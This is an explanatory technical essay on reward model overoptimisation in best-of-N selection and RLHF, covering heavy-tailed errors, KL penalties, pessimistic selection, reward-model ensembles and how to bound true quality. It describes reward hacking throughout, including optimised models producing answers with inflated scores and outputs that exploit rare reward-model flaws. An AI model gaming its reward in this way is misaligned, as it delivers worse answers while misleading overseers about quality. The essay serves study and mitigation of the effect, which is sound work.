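If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the model gives it a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88 per cent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities. A reward model can therefore rank the answers to one prompt, but a rule such as "publish anything above 3" has no consistent meaning until someone sets a zero point for each prompt.

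Developers use the scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, they generate N answers with the language model and return the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the language model so that its answers score higher on average.

A value function predicts future rewards, and anyone who runs the policy can check those predictions against the returns. A reward model predicts how people would judge a finished answer, and its score serves as the reward. A value function trained on these scores could predict them perfectly and still overestimate the quality of the answers. Reward models don't bootstrap, so their errors don't build up from step to step. But picking the highest-scoring answer still favours answers whose scores are too high, just as picking the highest value estimate favours overestimates.

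### Choosing the best of 100 answers

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are standard normal. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores $2.51 \times \sqrt2 \approx 3.55$ on average.

Its true quality is only half of that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal quality $V$ and normal error $X$, both with mean 0:

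$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{score} = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, quality and error contribute equally to a high score, so on average the winner's quality is 1.77 and its score is too high by 1.77. The selection still helps, because an answer picked at random has an average quality of 0. If the program could rank answers by true quality, the winner's quality would average 2.51.

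### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, more answers always mean higher quality. This can change if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. One error in 100 is then above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. (These errors average 2, but a constant shift doesn't affect which answer wins.) If quality is still standard normal, the averages for the winning answer are roughly:

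| Number of answers | Score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 177 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the expected quality of an answer falls back towards that of a random answer as its score rises. A score of 100 could come from an ordinary answer with an error of about 100, or from an answer with a quality of 3 and an error of 97. The two errors are almost equally likely, but a quality of 3 is very rare, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of high quality. In this example, the expected quality of an answer with a high score $s$ is about $3/s$.

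Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If quality and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavy compared with that of quality, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without limit as $t$ rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

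### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in 2022 and called it overoptimisation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored its answers with the large one.

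They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

For best-of-N selection, they compute it as $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt K$, the gain in the large model's score followed these curves:

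$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 100 answers, the gain would be gone at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

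Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its predicted and actual scores was almost the same.

Independent normal errors can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues suspect instead that optimisation produced answers unlike the training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

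#### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality, and the curve's fitting error was half that of a quadratic.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as N grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The change can be from rising to falling or from falling to rising. They use this result to search for the best N, which requires a sample of answers with known true quality.

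The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 if its score is between the 85th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01 per cent, and 0 otherwise. As the number of answers grows, average quality rises, falls and rises again. It is 0.40 for the best of ten answers, 0.10 for the best of 1,000 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if expected quality, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once. A developer who has found one peak needs evidence before assuming that this condition is met.

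Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons chosen without knowledge of the qualities, no method can raise average quality by more than

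$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part of the bound that involves $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of answers outside the comparisons, so the gain is at most the expected maximum over the suitable answers in them. This limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If $p$ is 0.001 and $\sigma$ is 1, increasing $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 2.9 to 3.6.

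Their experiment used a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so this test can't distinguish between the two logarithmic rules. With error-free labels, the square root fitted the results for the larger reward models better.

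The results support Aouad and colleagues' advice to let optimisation increase only with the logarithm of the amount of data. But their formula sets an upper limit on how much quality can improve and doesn't guarantee that a particular model improves at all. The measured peaks also come from choosing N with the judge's scores, which a developer with only the small reward model wouldn't have.

### Staying close to the starting model

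Developers commonly penalise the language model's KL divergence from a reference model during training, hoping to keep it where the reward model is accurate. Whether this limits overestimation depends on how heavy the tail of the reward model's error distribution is.

Suppose the error $X$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_X$ for answers from the starting model. A standard inequality, which Aouad and colleagues apply to quality, works equally well for the error. For any $t > 0$,

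$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le K + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{tX}\big] = K + \frac{t^2\sigma_X^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma_X$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le \sigma_X\sqrt{2K}$$

The optimised model's average score is therefore too high by at most $\sigma_X\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 100 answers in the normal example, this bound is 2.69 and the actual excess is 1.77. The bound holds even if the error depends on quality.

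With a heavy tail, no such limit exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$, any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some distribution $P$ has a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from $Q$ below $\epsilon$. In the earlier error distribution, for example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. A model that produces them 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is again about 20 but the divergence is 0.00015. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so average quality hardly changes.

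Such a model exists in theory, but training may not produce it. Kwa and colleagues also show that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best model under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high quality as the penalty weakens. They doubt that quality and error are independent in practice.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 ordinary chatbot answers looked approximately normal, but one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If 1 per cent of answers were the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring for these models, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A sample of 16,000 answers also has an 85 per cent chance of missing a flaw that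 occurs once in 100,000.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. It didn't raise the true quality reached at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Pessimistic selection

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) make the weaker assumption that the error's mean square over the starting model's answers to a prompt is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Even this rules out the heavy-tailed example above, whose mean squared error is infinite.

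Best-of-N selection makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was before. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error in the winning score is therefore at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, this bound is 0.1 for four answers and 0.5 for 100. At 400 answers it reaches 1, which is no longer informative because no error can be larger than that.

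A larger N also makes it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates. Huang and colleagues compare the result with any policy $\pi^*$ that the starting model covers. They measure coverage by $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the answers $\pi^*$ gives. Up to a constant factor, and for large enough N, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{R\,C\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

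where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The best N balances the two terms, but the remaining loss can still be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. They also prove that in the worst case every method loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is of order $\varepsilon$.

Their own method reaches that order by sampling from the candidates instead of always taking the top one. Each answer gets the weight

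$$w(y) = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ makes the average weight 1. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.2$, the program picks them with probabilities of 0, 8, 33 and 58 per cent. With $\beta = 0.05$, it always picks the last.

These weights maximise the average score minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the starting model. That divergence averages the squared change in each answer's probability, so together with $\varepsilon^2$ it limits the average error directly, which KL divergence can't do. With enough candidates, the loss is at most of order

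$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

This guarantee doesn't depend on $N$, so generating more answers can't make it worse. Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives the optimal order, but a developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the language model and 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer:

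| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the others. Many of the differences in the wider tests weren't statistically significant. The comparison also uses the best $\beta$ for pessimistic selection but doesn't tune N for best-of-N.

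#### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative, because it penalises any departure from typical answers to the same degree. They apply a separate penalty to each answer. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its squared prediction error $u(y)$ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The program then picks the answer with the highest

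$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,u(y)$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. Their theorem assumes that true quality is a linear function of an answer's features, along with strong conditions on the networks and the distribution of answers. The cautious choice $y_{\text{c}}$ then beats the best-of-N choice $y_{\text{b}}$ by an amount that grows with N:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*(y_{\text{c}}) - r^*(y_{\text{b}})] \gtrsim \sqrt{\ln N}$$

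Here $r^*$ is true quality. The cautious choice's shortfall from the best candidate also becomes negligible relative to that candidate's quality as N grows.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the OASST reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on school mathematics (GSM8K), then tested it there, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The figures are percentages of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

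| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, the program did best when it ignored the reward score altogether and picked the most familiar answer, so using the reward score made its results worse.

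Yu and colleagues call the penalised score a lower confidence bound, but the penalty isn't calibrated to a failure rate. It is based on prediction error, which measures how unfamiliar an answer is rather than how wrong its reward is. In one of their examples, the penalty favoured a correct answer partly because that answer followed the required format. A wrong answer in a familiar format could also get a low penalty. More accurate feature predictors made selection slightly worse, because they predicted unusual answers well too.

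### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach scores each answer with several reward models, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turning each into five reward models, for a total of 25 for each task and model size. They combined the scores of five reward models at a time by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the minimum worked less well.

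The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On one summarisation task, the smallest models averaged 65.8 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Yet two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, and they overestimated each other's top-ranked answers. So ensembles of models with different pretraining did better than ensembles whose models differed only in later training, and both beat single reward models.

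Eisenstein and colleagues offer no theorem, but a simple calculation illustrates the limit. Suppose each reward model's error consists of a part that all models share, with variance $\tau^2$, and a separate independent part, with variance $\omega^2$. The average of $m$ models then has an error variance of

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{m}$$

If both variances are one half, a single model has the same error as in the first example. For the best of 100 answers, the winning score is then 1.77 too high with one model and 1.19 with five, and it would still be 1.02 too high with infinitely many.

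As with ensembles of value functions, errors that all the reward models share never appear as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. Summaries became too short when tuned for factual accuracy and too long when tuned for general quality, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused stock formats. All the reward models in the ensemble had similar faults, so averaging their scores did not remove the faults.

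### Checking a bound without a true score

All these guarantees depend on some property of the error between the score and true quality, such as its tail, its mean square or the part that reward models share. Measuring that error requires knowing the true quality. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues use a larger reward model in place of true quality, so their results describe how well one model approximates another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, and that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

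A judge with similar training can also hide the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it judged, so they added a second judge not trained on those data. They also note that an earlier study by Bai and colleagues may have measured too small a gap, because the reward models it used for training and measurement shared pretraining data, although they were trained on separate comparisons.

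Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final answer. But faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer, and most uses of a chatbot have no answer key.

A developer can still get a valid bound on judged quality by testing the whole selection procedure. The developer fixes the language model, the reward model and N, draws new prompts from the planned use, and asks independent people to rate only the winning answers. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence with 600 prompts, as in the earlier calculation for policies. An average rating of 0.83 then means, at that confidence level, the expected rating is at least 0.78.

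If the raters themselves are too generous by up to 0.1 on average, the bound on true quality falls to 0.68, and more prompts won't raise it above 0.73. The developer has to justify the figure of 0.1 separately, for example by having experts spend much longer on a random sample of the winning answers.

The result also holds only for the N that was tested. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a flaw that gives it the highest possible score. With 100 candidates per prompt, such an answer appears for one prompt in 1,000, so a test with 600 prompts will probably miss it. With 10,000 candidates, it appears for almost one prompt in ten.
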